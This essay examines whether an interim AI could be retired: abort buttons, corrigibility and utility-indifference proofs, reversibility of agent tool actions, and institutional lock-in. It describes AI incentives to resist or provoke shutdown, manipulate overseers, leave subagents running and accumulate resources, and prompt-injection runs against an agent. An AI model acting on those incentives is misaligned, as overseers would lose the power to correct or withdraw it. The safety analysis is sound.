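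A planned wind-down gives people time to prepare before a system is actually withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o's users had about two weeks' notice of its final retirement, although business and education customers could keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list notice periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, both retired later that year. These periods are short because users had other models to turn to, whereas a power network might need years.

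An interim AI could publish an estimate of how long it would take to withdraw safely from each service, and update it as people come to rely on the service more. Engineers could check the estimates against what happens during outages, and people could see when withdrawing from a service was starting to take too long. The wind-down plan would also need a version for an immediate stop, with people already holding the manuals, keys and spare parts, because they couldn't rely on an AI they no longer trusted to hand them over.

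## Machines, copies and knowledge that outlast the AI

Even people who hold the manuals, keys and spare parts may have to deal with things the AI made that keep going without it. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI that is told to paint a car pink. It begins by building nanomachines, microscopic robots that copy themselves and will then paint the car. If someone presses the shutdown button, the AI suspends itself, but the nanomachines it has already made may carry on.

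### Shutdown and abort

Yudkowsky's remedy is an abort button. The AI would design the nanomachines so that one instruction, given at any moment, makes all of them, including copies of copies, destroy themselves. An abort stops the AI, as a shutdown does, but also winds up its half-finished work with little net effect on the world. The AI has to plan for this before it builds the first machine, because nobody can easily add a self-destruct function to a trillion machines that have already spread.

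Self-copying makes small failures serious. Suppose there are a trillion nanomachines, their number doubles every day, and all but one in a million shut down when they receive the abort instruction. The remaining million will grow back to a trillion in twenty days. If these machines inherited the fault that kept their ancestors running, a second abort instruction won't stop them.

A verdict to stand down doesn't always call for an abort. If an AI has built vaccine factories, humanity may want to remove the AI but keep the factories. The factories would then need new owners, and a self-destruct function would endanger them. The abort button is for works that nobody could take over or that would do harm if left running unattended.

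### Subagents and successors

An AI can also leave behind other programs, or subagents. Carey and Everitt warn that switching off an advanced system may be ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. They cite Orseau's *The Multi-slot Framework* (2014), which models multiple AIs that can be copied. Stopping one running program doesn't end an AI that has copies.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked in *Corrigibility* (2015) how to build an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They required, among other things, that the AI create subagents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands. An initial dynamic may rewrite itself, and each revision during the interim period is a successor that could lose the shutdown behaviour by accident.

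Arbital's *Utility indifference* suggests putting the behaviour into the AI's goals. If an AI wants to suspend itself whenever someone presses the button, it should keep the code for doing so, write that code if it is missing, and pass the behaviour on to whatever it builds. But it is hard to give an AI this goal without side effects. Suppose the AI scores its results by a normal utility function *U_N* while the button is unpressed, and by a shutdown utility function *U_S* afterwards. If shutting down scores too low, the AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it scores too high, the AI has a reason to get the button pressed, and might do harm to alarm its programmers into it.

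Utility indifference, a technique from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, balances the two. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the AI takes a first action *a*₁, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a second action. If someone has pressed it, the AI receives *U_S* plus a correction:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

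The first term gives the AI the score it would have expected without the shutdown. The second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any of its score to change the odds of a press.

The correction also removes the AI's reason to prepare for a shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that is starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery come to a safe halt when someone presses the button, at the price of a little extra work. With invented figures, the choice looks like this:

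| | Machinery ignores the button | Machinery halts safely |
|---|---|---|
| *U_N* if nobody presses the button | 100 | 99 |
| *U_S* if someone presses it | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction | 1,100 | 99 |
| Total if someone presses it | 100 | 99 |

The correction grows with the harm the shutdown would cause, so it cancels that harm in the AI's total. The AI therefore chooses the machinery that ignores the button in order to gain 1. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain and however bad the shutdown. Until someone presses the button, the AI behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody will. Soares and colleagues also note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the AI act as though it held false beliefs, which leads it to accept bad gambles.

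An AI under utility indifference could therefore obey a verdict to stand down and still leave many machines running, because month after month it had skipped small tasks that only matter if it has to stop. It wouldn't need to resist or deceive anyone.

Soares and colleagues also warn against telling the AI to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might then use enormous resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. Designers have to decide how much of the AI's ordinary work to give up so that it can shut down cleanly, and the 2015 paper leaves that question open.

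### Preparing for either instruction

Causal indifference handles the construction project better. Jessica Taylor described it in 2016 in a forum post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Imagine a hidden three-sided die. On a very rare result *a*, an invisible mechanism keeps the button from going down. On an equally rare result *b*, the mechanism presses the button by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The AI sees whether the button goes down but not the die, and it cares only about the two rare results:

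$$U = q\,[X=a]\,U_N + (1-q)\,[X=b]\,U_S.$$

Here *X* is the result of the die, each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and designers choose the weight *q*. In both cases that count, pushing on the button or guarding it makes no difference, so the AI has no reason to do either. But the quality of the shutdown now counts. With *q* at ½, machinery that ignores the button is worth (100 − 1,000)/2 = −450 in the example, and machinery that halts safely is worth 99/2 = 49.5, so the AI does the extra work to make the machinery halt safely.

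Carey and Everitt's proof that utility indifference produces an AI that obeys has to assume that the AI will still be able to stop whatever its normal task led it to do first. Their proof for causal indifference needs a weaker assumption, that some way of acting leaves the AI able to stop, because the AI will then look for it. The result also assumes that the policy keeps the overseer vigilant.

The designers set *q*, just as they would set a minimum weight for the shutdown verdict, so the AI's growing confidence doesn't weaken it. They still have to choose it sensibly, because in the example the AI neglects the machinery again once *q* is above about 0.999. Taylor also points out that a *q* very close to 1 turns the method into a variant of utility indifference.

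An AI with this objective also postpones important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed, for the same reason that a planner might wait before flooding a valley. Waiting is good behavior for an interim AI, but the AI also gathers resources in the meantime, since they are useful under either instruction. That is much less desirable, because people who wanted to remove the AI would have to take those resources back.

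Taylor presented the method as a failure. Because the AI ignores the ordinary cases, it acts as if the button had nothing to do with whether people try to press it, and anyone with normal beliefs can win bets against it. More seriously, the AI plans for a world in which the button is stuck. People who failed to shut it down in that world might bomb it, so the AI has a reason to prevent this in advance, for instance by manipulating them. Causal indifference therefore gives the AI a reason to prepare its own machinery for a shutdown, but also a reason to weaken people's ability to stop it by force if the shutdown fails.

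Indifference also doesn't keep the AI from interfering with the overseer's judgment. In an example by Carey and Everitt, an AI earns a small bonus for manipulating its overseer, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they want. An AI with either kind of indifference chooses to manipulate, and the overseer's average utility is −¼, lower than if the AI had shut down.

### What people could take back

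An AI that did prepare for both instructions would need to know which of its works it could undo. They differ in what taking them back involves:

| Kind of work | Example | What taking it back involves |
|---|---|---|
| Removable | Rented servers, a delivery agent with a working off switch | Switching it off or ending the contract |
| Replaceable at a cost | A dam, a rebuilt power grid | Money, labour and years of construction |
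| Self-spreading | Nanomachines, altered organisms, programs that copy themselves | Finding every copy, or waiting for a built-in limit |
| Informational | A published method, the weights of a model | Nobody can take it back |

A single project usually has several kinds of parts, some easier to undo than others. People can pull down a drug factory, but the chemists will still know the recipe. Parts can also become harder to undo over time. A delivery service that was removable at first can become costly to replace because the drivers have left. Whether a verdict to stand down can be carried out depends on the state of each part when the verdict arrives.

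Engineers have built some large works with withdrawal in mind, though this can be costly. France requires that its planned deep repository for radioactive waste remain reversible for at least 100 years, so that later generations can change course and recover the waste. At the Asse salt mine in Germany, by contrast, operators deposited about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste in the 1960s and 1970s with no plan for getting them out. Water has been seeping into the mine for decades. A 2013 law requires the operator to retrieve the drums, which means building a new shaft and handling waste that may be badly damaged.

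The drawback of retrievable storage is that people have to maintain and guard the open tunnels for a century. An untended repository is safest with its tunnels filled and sealed, but each seal makes the waste harder to recover. If society collapses or loses interest while the tunnels are still open, the waste may be less secure than if people had sealed them at the start. An AI that keeps its works easy to dismantle likewise needs people to maintain the means of dismantling them.

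A gene normally reaches about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all offspring inherit it, and a few released mosquitoes could in principle change a whole wild population. A daisy-chain drive is a self-limiting version that designers split into separate elements. Element C makes B spread and B makes A spread, but nothing makes C spread. As C dies out, B loses its advantage and declines, and then A declines too. If carriers of C leave 20% fewer offspring in each generation, about a tenth as many carriers remain after ten generations.

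This limit needs no signal from anyone, so it would have helped with the trillion nanomachines. But a rare genetic rearrangement could let one element copy itself, and the drive might then spread without limit. The evidence for such designs comes from models and laboratory work. Even a drive that worked perfectly wouldn't undo what happened while it was active. If mosquitoes disappear from a valley for ten years, the birds that ate them may have gone elsewhere.

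An interim AI could give its software agents a similar limit. Each agent could hold permissions that expire after a week unless people renew them, so that forgotten copies would stop by themselves. The AI shouldn't be able to renew the permissions on its own, and expiry would be a poor choice for an agent that controls ventilators.

Nothing comparable exists for knowledge. If a published method is deleted, readers still have their copies and may already have acted on it. An AI's weights are information too. If OpenAI gave GPT-4o's supporters the weights they ask for, anyone with suitable hardware could keep running the model, whatever OpenAI later decided. If an interim AI published its own weights, a complete shutdown would no longer be possible.

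Some irreversible publications, such as instructions for making a vaccine, make a stand-down easier. But if an AI publishes instructions for building another like itself, people may retire it and soon face a second one, built by someone who never consulted humanity. Humanity might also decide on reflection that it would have liked to make its scientific discoveries itself, and an AI that has already published them can't undo that. This loss seems bearable for a cure, but perhaps less so for the answers to every open question in mathematics. A general ban on publication would be a mistake, but before each release an interim AI should consider who could use the material after the AI is gone, and for what.

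### Restoring the record and restoring the world

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer the most detailed evidence so far on undoing what software agents do. They sorted 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to files, databases and online services. The tools fall into five classes:

| Class | What recovery would take | Number of tools | Example |
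|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | 333 | Reading from a database |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | 31 | Saving a new version of some code |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | 18 | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | Clearing the list of changes to be saved |
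| R4, irreversible | No known remedy | 115 | Overwriting database entries |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the irreversible class. An action counts as restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup can move a private file edit from R4 to R1, but it can't do this for a disclosure, whose class the rules don't allow anyone to lower.

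The classification is still a draft. Its program gave the expected answer in all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi took the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows them. Sufi also reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft in 75 cases. The disagreement was greatest for the restorable class, where only one of 31 tools kept its label and the other 30 moved to classes for effects that are harder to undo. A review by one person with AI help can't settle which ratings are right, but the result suggests that people easily overestimate how much an undo command covers.

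Waghmare and Sufi then applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the AI company Anthropic. In some runs, attackers had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. The researchers could trace a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. A gate that used the classes and tracked what the agent had read would have paused that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a gate that only paused before changes. It would have paused for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, nine more than the simpler gate. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Such a visit looks like reading, but an agent that has read private data can irreversibly release it in the address it requests.

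The recovery experiments are more relevant to a stand-down. In one, an agent edited a file and somebody else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work in all four test files. A procedure that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both had changed the same line, the procedure left the file alone because it could not separate the two edits.

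Databases and code had similar problems. After an agent created a table and someone added a row to it, deleting the table restored the database's earlier state exactly but destroyed the row. When a colleague saved a new version of some code after the agent did, the usual undo command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. Even without a later change, undoing a save in the middle of a merge lost the markers that showed the merge was unfinished. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while drafts in a richer editor were lost in all three.

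These were small artificial cases, chosen because they might cause trouble, so they don't show how often undo fails in general. But they show that undo can score perfectly on returning to the starting state and still fail to preserve what others have done since.

With an interim AI, the changes to preserve are those made by all of humanity. Suppose the AI reorganises a country's land registry in its first year and keeps a complete copy of the old one. Five years later the verdict is to stand down. Restoring the copy exactly would return houses to people who have since sold them and leave out every house built in between, so thousands of families would have a dispute over their homes. To withdraw the AI properly, people would have to remove its changes and keep their own. This gets harder every year, as people base more of their own decisions on the AI's.

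A log of reversible steps is still worth keeping, because people can't separate the AI's changes from their own without knowing what the AI changed. But the log should also record who has built on each change, and some changes, like the edits to the same line, won't be possible to undo cleanly.

### When the abort mechanism is itself a danger

A world full of machines that destroy themselves on command doesn't sound safe. The command may fail when people need it, someone may give it by mistake or out of malice, and carrying it out may require the AI that people want to stop.

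Suppose again that the chance of a stand-down is 0.1 and that works which nobody can remove would then do 200 units of harm. An abort mechanism that succeeds nine times out of ten prevents 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 units of harm on average. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of a false alarm during the interim period. If a false alarm would only destroy some painting robots, a loss of 50 units, the mechanism does 1 unit of harm on average and is well worth having. If the works supply a city's water and their sudden loss would do 1,000 units of harm, the mechanism does 20 units of harm on average, and people would be better off without it. So the objection is a good one against self-destruct functions in things people need to live, but a weak one against them in nanomachines that paint cars.

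The AI may cause the false alarm itself. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI under utility indifference that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, it expects 10. This is because it values its options as if the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Such an AI would abort projects whenever they went badly by its own standard, even if people still wanted them.

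*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it learns how to escape human control, it shuts itself down and harms nobody. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. That may be right for an AI in a laboratory, but if a city depends on the AI, a sudden shutdown would itself cause harm, and the argument holds only if the AI is cautious in Carey and Everitt's sense.

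The need for the AI's help is the hardest part of the objection. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if it receives a shutdown signal when it has put up half a building. If it lets go of the machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down what it has built, parts of the AI have to stay active for hours or days. They also doubt that designers could safely tell an AI to dispose of dangerous materials, because it might satisfy the wording in an unintended way. And people who no longer trust the AI won't want to let it run a demolition for several more days.

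Designers can reduce this reliance by separating the steps. Halting all copying and expansion usually needs no judgment, so a small program that engineers have checked, or an expiring permission, can do it without the AI. Controls in each machine can bring it to a safe stop. People can then decide what to dismantle, keep or hand over, and they may take years to do so if nothing is spreading in the meantime. A false alarm would also do less damage because the first step destroys nothing, though even a pause can hurt people if the service has to keep growing.

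These measures fail for some things an AI might build. A self-copying machine might keep copying itself despite both the signal and its built-in limit, or only the AI might understand how to take a reactor apart. If an interim AI can't provide a way to undo such things without its help, it has a strong reason not to build them before the verdict, however good the abort button's design looks.

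## Institutions that make the AI's role permanent

Incentives and laws may make it impossible to retire an AI even if people know how to dismantle everything it has built. Suppose a government appoints an AI to run its tax office for two years. The old software still works and trained officials are ready to take over. But thousands of firms have built their accounts around the AI, its suppliers employ half a city, and a new statute requires a two-thirds vote to replace it.

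Lock-in occurs when an arrangement becomes so hard to change that it persists whatever people later want. It is an extreme case of path dependence, in which early events that could easily have gone another way continue to shape what follows.

### How a temporary arrangement becomes permanent

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them. In a version with invented figures, towns choose between AI and human administration, one after another in random order. Half the towns value AI administration at 10 and human administration at 6, and the other half value them the other way round. A town also gains 1 for each other town with the same system, because they can share records and staff.

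At first, each town picks the system it prefers. Let *n*ₐ be the number of towns with the AI and *n*ₕ the number with human administration. A town that prefers human administration will still choose the AI if

$$6 + n_A > 10 + n_H, \quad \text{that is, if } n_A - n_H > 4.$$

Once either the AI or human administration is five towns ahead, every later town chooses that system. Each is equally likely to get there first, and on average this happens after 25 towns have chosen.

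Suppose that 55 towns have the AI and 5 have human administration when the verdict arrives, and that all 60 would by then prefer human administration. A town with the AI gets 6 + 54 = 60 if it stays and 10 + 5 = 15 if it switches alone, so it stays, even though each town would get 10 + 59 = 69 if they all switched together.

An agreed date solves this problem. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight in 1967, although no driver could safely have changed sides alone. A verdict to stand down could likewise set a date for the towns to switch. Increasing returns are therefore a fairly weak form of lock-in, as long as some authority can order the switch and nobody with a stake in the old system can block it.

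An interim AI would soon give some people a stake in keeping it. Suppose 1,000 firms each earn 10 million a year from its services, while keeping it costs 100 million citizens 200 each. The citizens lose 20 billion in total, twice what the firms gain. But each firm can justify spending millions on lobbying, while few citizens will spend much time campaigning to save 200. Many of these firms may have had no stake in the AI before the government appointed it.

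Legal entitlements make such interests harder to override. If a firm has a 30-year contract to run the AI's data centres at a profit of 2 billion a year, and the government cancels it after five years, the firm may claim up to 50 billion in lost profits. Lawyers can limit this cost by writing a right to cancel into the contract. An entitlement held by the AI itself would be a more serious obstacle, because a legal right not to be switched off would make it illegal to carry out a verdict to stand down.

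The law can make itself difficult to change. If a bare majority passes a statute that only two-thirds can repeal, the statute survives even when 66% want it gone. An amendment to the United States Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block one, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. High thresholds are useful because they protect minorities and basic rights from temporary majorities. But if they protect the AI's position, the third of the population that benefits most from the AI can keep it in place.

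### Yudkowsky's one-way hatch

The procedure for finding out what humanity wants can also become permanent. Yudkowsky considered an alternative to CEV in which the AI gives each person what they want according to their own extrapolated volition, with no collective judgment. He thought this might make sense as a final arrangement but rejected it as a starting point. Humanity could use a collective procedure to adopt an individual one but could not then go back, which he called "a one-way hatch". An individual procedure gives people's separate volitions no way to rewrite the rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals interact, so programmers who started with one would have to get those rules right the first time or make their mistakes permanent.

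He gave the example of infants. The expectation that a baby will grow into an ordinary adult comes from its genes and its parents, and may not exist in the mind of a six-month-old. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something else. Under an individual procedure, the programmers would have settled this question without meaning to, whereas a collective procedure would let humanity decide it, along with whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

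The asymmetry also affects a stand-down. Under an individual procedure, each person might be able to dismiss the AI from their own life, but there would be no procedure for retiring it on behalf of humanity.

People who live under an individual procedure could still agree to set up a common one, but they could not bind anyone who refused. If one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people would remain outside it, as would infants, who are unable to consent.

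A more serious difficulty is that a collective body that can dissolve itself may not want to. In 1641 England's Long Parliament secured a law that nobody could dissolve it without its consent. Soldiers expelled its remaining members in 1653, and it voted to dissolve itself only in 1660, after some of them had returned. The parliament of Franco's Spain, by contrast, voted 425 to 59 in 1976 for a reform that replaced it with an elected one.

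Yudkowsky's collective procedure has some protection against this, because it is based on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, and most people have no office or salary to lose. It still needs a rule for how many people must agree. If the rule requires two-thirds and only 60% want the procedure to end, it cannot become an individual procedure either.

Starting with the collective procedure therefore preserves more choice only if people have a realistic chance of ending it. Suppose humanity ought to end it and has a 2% chance of doing so each year. The average wait would be 50 years. That is better than an individual procedure that can never change, unless collective rule does more harm in those 50 years than the individual procedure's permanent mistakes would ever do.

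### How long an AI could preserve an institution

Past regimes fell because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed who held power, or soldiers stopped obeying. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these causes. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

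The paper begins with how an institution could preserve its goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its founders would have thought about new cases. With AGI, the founders could instead store an entire artificial mind that had studied their intentions, and later generations could consult it. Keeping several copies would protect it from damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong about some item, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. If the copies are spread around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

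The institution also has to keep its AI staff loyal to those goals. AIs that learn from experience may gradually change their values. The institution could often reset them to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise the others, and put important decisions to a vote of many copies. In difficult cases, it could start up the original mind, which has had no time to change. It could also keep the AIs from hearing arguments that tend to alter their values and, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy.

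Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and disasters. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world militarily and economically. It could then build far more loyal AIs than possible rebels and have them watch everyone who might be a threat. Natural disasters large enough to destroy every copy are extremely rare. The main remaining limits would be alien civilisations and, eventually, running out of usable resources.

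Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely people are to try it. They consider the steps about storage and disruption solid and the step about loyalty less certain, partly because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI. Their conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption of dominance. They explain how an institution that already controls the world could keep control, but an interim AI might never have that much power.

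According to the conclusion, the institution would pursue its values until something outside stopped it, "or until the values in question imply that they should stop". That exception matters for a stand-down because the same methods could preserve a duty to retire as faithfully as a claim to rule, depending on which the founders chose.

An institution can become this stable in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then secures another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If an interim AI's supporters have a 10% risk of losing control in each term, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten terms. If they can halve the risk after each term, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing control. MacAskill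 warns that the point of no return may therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

Readers on LessWrong raised objections to MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*. One thought that the ability to redesign minds would act like faster evolution, so groups that fixed their values would lose to groups that could still adapt. *AGI and Lock-in* answers that a dominant institution could prevent competitors from arising, though this again assumes dominance. Another reader doubted that distant star systems could stay in close enough contact to remain alike. The paper's answer is that colonies would not need to communicate if each carried an exact copy of the same goals.

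A more sympathetic reader of the same summary on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in institutions, so institutions will change less once those slow down. That is a good reason to expect slower change, but not permanence. Other writers had doubts about lock-in before MacAskill's paper appeared. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* admitted that the blog's earlier argument that societies could stay stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy". Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* called it contentious to claim, as MacAskill had in a 2022 book, that history shows early plasticity followed by rigidity.

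If people cannot retire an interim AI for a century, almost everyone now alive will die before a verdict to stand down takes effect. That is a problem regardless of who is right about timescales of billions of years.

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, also sees a good use for gradual extension. He suggests that the country leading in AI could invite all the others to a one-month constitutional convention. The delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year, renegotiate it, and take more time whenever they needed it. Jacob Watts replied that ever longer conventions, first for a month and then for a year, also describe a world sliding into lock-in. An interim period that keeps getting longer raises the same suspicion. Much depends on who approves each extension and whether they could refuse it without causing a disaster.

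### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any dominant institution and without any AI seeking power. People influence governments and markets explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly because these institutions cannot function without their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government that wants a strong economy therefore has to keep its people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even if it doesn't care about them.

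AI could gradually remove governments' need for their citizens' work and taxes. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that let faster and cheaper AIs decide. People expect the AIs to improve, so they invest less in their own skills, and the AIs' advantage grows. Wages shrink as a share of income, and governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits. According to Kulveit and colleagues, such governments have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented.

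If a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would cost it most of its income. If that share falls to 5%, the state can ignore the strike. Similarly, a ruler needs the consent of human soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, but no longer needs it if obedient machines replace them.

These changes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but lose their influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, since growth and living standards might look excellent.

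By the time a verdict to stand down arrived, the institutions that had to carry it out might be able to ignore the people who wanted it. Even if the AI were willing to stop, the ministries and companies that owned its computers would have strong reasons to restart it or replace it with one that didn't check what humanity wanted.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that such outcomes are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Critics of the theory argue that aligned AIs would work for people. They could invest their owners' money, warn them when a policy would reduce their influence, and help them resist it. If so, humanity would lose control only if the AIs were misaligned or a small group seized power, and both dangers are already familiar.

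This objection is strong if most AIs serve individuals, but weaker if they mainly serve companies and ministries, whose interests differ from those of the people in them. Good advice may also not be enough, because the 60 towns could all know that they would be better off with human administration and still none of them would switch alone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while people still did half the work, institutions would still need them. Nobody has observed an economy that runs without human labour, so the estimate of ten times and any higher figure are guesses.

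*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it might be a grave mistake not to give control to an aligned AI that could do better. This may well be true of many decisions. But people can let an AI run a service and keep the power to take it back, so the possible benefits are a poor argument for making the transfer permanent.

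### Protecting the right to retire the AI

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. It regards giving them high-stakes power that nobody can revoke as a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it would prefer to avoid that step for now. The constitution describes only Anthropic's own approach, so it doesn't bind governments or competitors, and Anthropic can revise it.

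A law giving people the permanent right to retire the AI would be a stronger guarantee. But those who profit from the AI will try to repeal the law if that is easy, and making it hard to repeal is itself a kind of lock-in. The way out is to distinguish a law that fixes who decides from one that fixes what they decide.

In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales, an Australian state, made it illegal to abolish its upper house without a referendum. It also required a referendum to repeal this rule, because otherwise a later parliament could have repealed it and then abolished the house. A new government tried to do both without a referendum, and the courts stopped it. The rule moved the choice from politicians to voters, who rejected abolition in a 1961 referendum.

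The table applies this distinction to an interim AI. In each case, the rule itself is very hard to change.

| Rule | What people can still decide |
|---|---|
| A simple majority may retire the AI | Whether to keep it or retire it |
| Only a two-thirds majority may retire the AI | The same, but just over a third can keep it in place |
| The AI must shut down permanently on a fixed date, whatever people want | Nothing about its future |
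| The AI enforces a constitution that nobody may amend | Only what the constitution leaves open |

The rule that the AI must stand down on a fixed date can also remove choice, since humanity might turn out to want it to stay. The first rule best protects the verdict, whether that is to stay or to stand down. It comes close to what Finnveden and colleagues consider plausibly good, an institution that is stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic votes and moral reflection.

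The rule also needs someone to enforce it. MacAskill describes an AGI that enforces a constitution and controls the armed forces and police. Such an AGI could in principle defend people's right to retire every other AI, but nobody could then safely retire the AGI. People therefore have to control the final means of enforcement, such as the courts, the keys and the power supply. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies, because a formal right does little if the institutions that should uphold it no longer depend on people.

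A simple majority might also retire a useful AI in a panic. One remedy is to let a majority suspend the AI at once but require a second vote some months later to retire it permanently. This delays permanent retirement slightly without giving a minority a veto, but it helps only if people can manage without the AI during the suspension.

Finally, humanity might one day want to give up the right to retire the AI, perhaps because people have concluded that the AI is a person. An absolute ban on repealing that right would rule this out, but a very high threshold for repeal would allow it while making an accidental or self-interested repeal unlikely. It makes sense to set this threshold far above the one for retiring the AI, because giving up the right may be permanent, while people who retire the AI by mistake may be able to build another.

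## Early actions that change the verdict itself

Even if people keep the legal right to retire the AI, its off switch works, and engineers can run every service without it, the AI's early conduct could still prevent a stand-down by changing what people want. If it has been a patient and useful companion for ten years, the people whose wishes it extrapolates have lived with it all that time, and the youngest have never known life without it. That experience changes their values. Shutdown may also have become more disruptive over those years, which can alter a verdict even if people's values stay the same.

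### A verdict that depends on itself

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look ahead to what people will come to value, so that nobody destroys those things in the meantime. But the AI's decisions will heavily shape that future, so its prediction of what people will value depends on what it decides to do, which in turn depends on the prediction. Yudkowsky left this order-of-evaluation problem unsolved.

He did accept one kind of procedure, in which the AI asks what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, puts the same question to the improved Fred, and repeats this until the answer stops changing. The AI can't ask what Fred would mean by wisdom if he were wiser, because the definition would then rely on its own result.

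When the question is about the AI's own role, the repetition may settle on either of two answers. Suppose that if the AI expects to stay, it openly takes on many services, and 70% of people come to want it to stay. If it expects to stand down, it keeps to the background, and 60% want it gone. Both predictions come true, so the AI will confirm whichever one it starts with. In other cases the repetition might never settle, for example if people would tire of an AI that planned to stay but miss one that planned to leave.

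The designers also have to decide whether to include the AI in the world where the extrapolated people grow up. Including it means that its own plans affect the verdict. If the designers leave it out, the AI models a history that differs more each year from the one people are living through.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier and scores 10, while medicine scores 1. A child who knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

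Let *hₙ* be the agent's complete history of actions and observations. A learning process *ρ* gives each possible reward function *R* a probability after each such history. The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

Here *μ* is a possible world, *ξ* is the agent's initial belief about which world is real, and *η* gives the probability of each reward function in each world. The history matters only as evidence about *μ*. If the parents are certain to agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

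A process is unriggable if the agent can't change the reward function that it expects to learn on average. Let *e*ρ(*hₙ*) be the average of the reward functions after history *hₙ*, weighted by their probabilities. From any earlier history *hₘ*, the expected value

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy *π*. If it isn't, the process is riggable.

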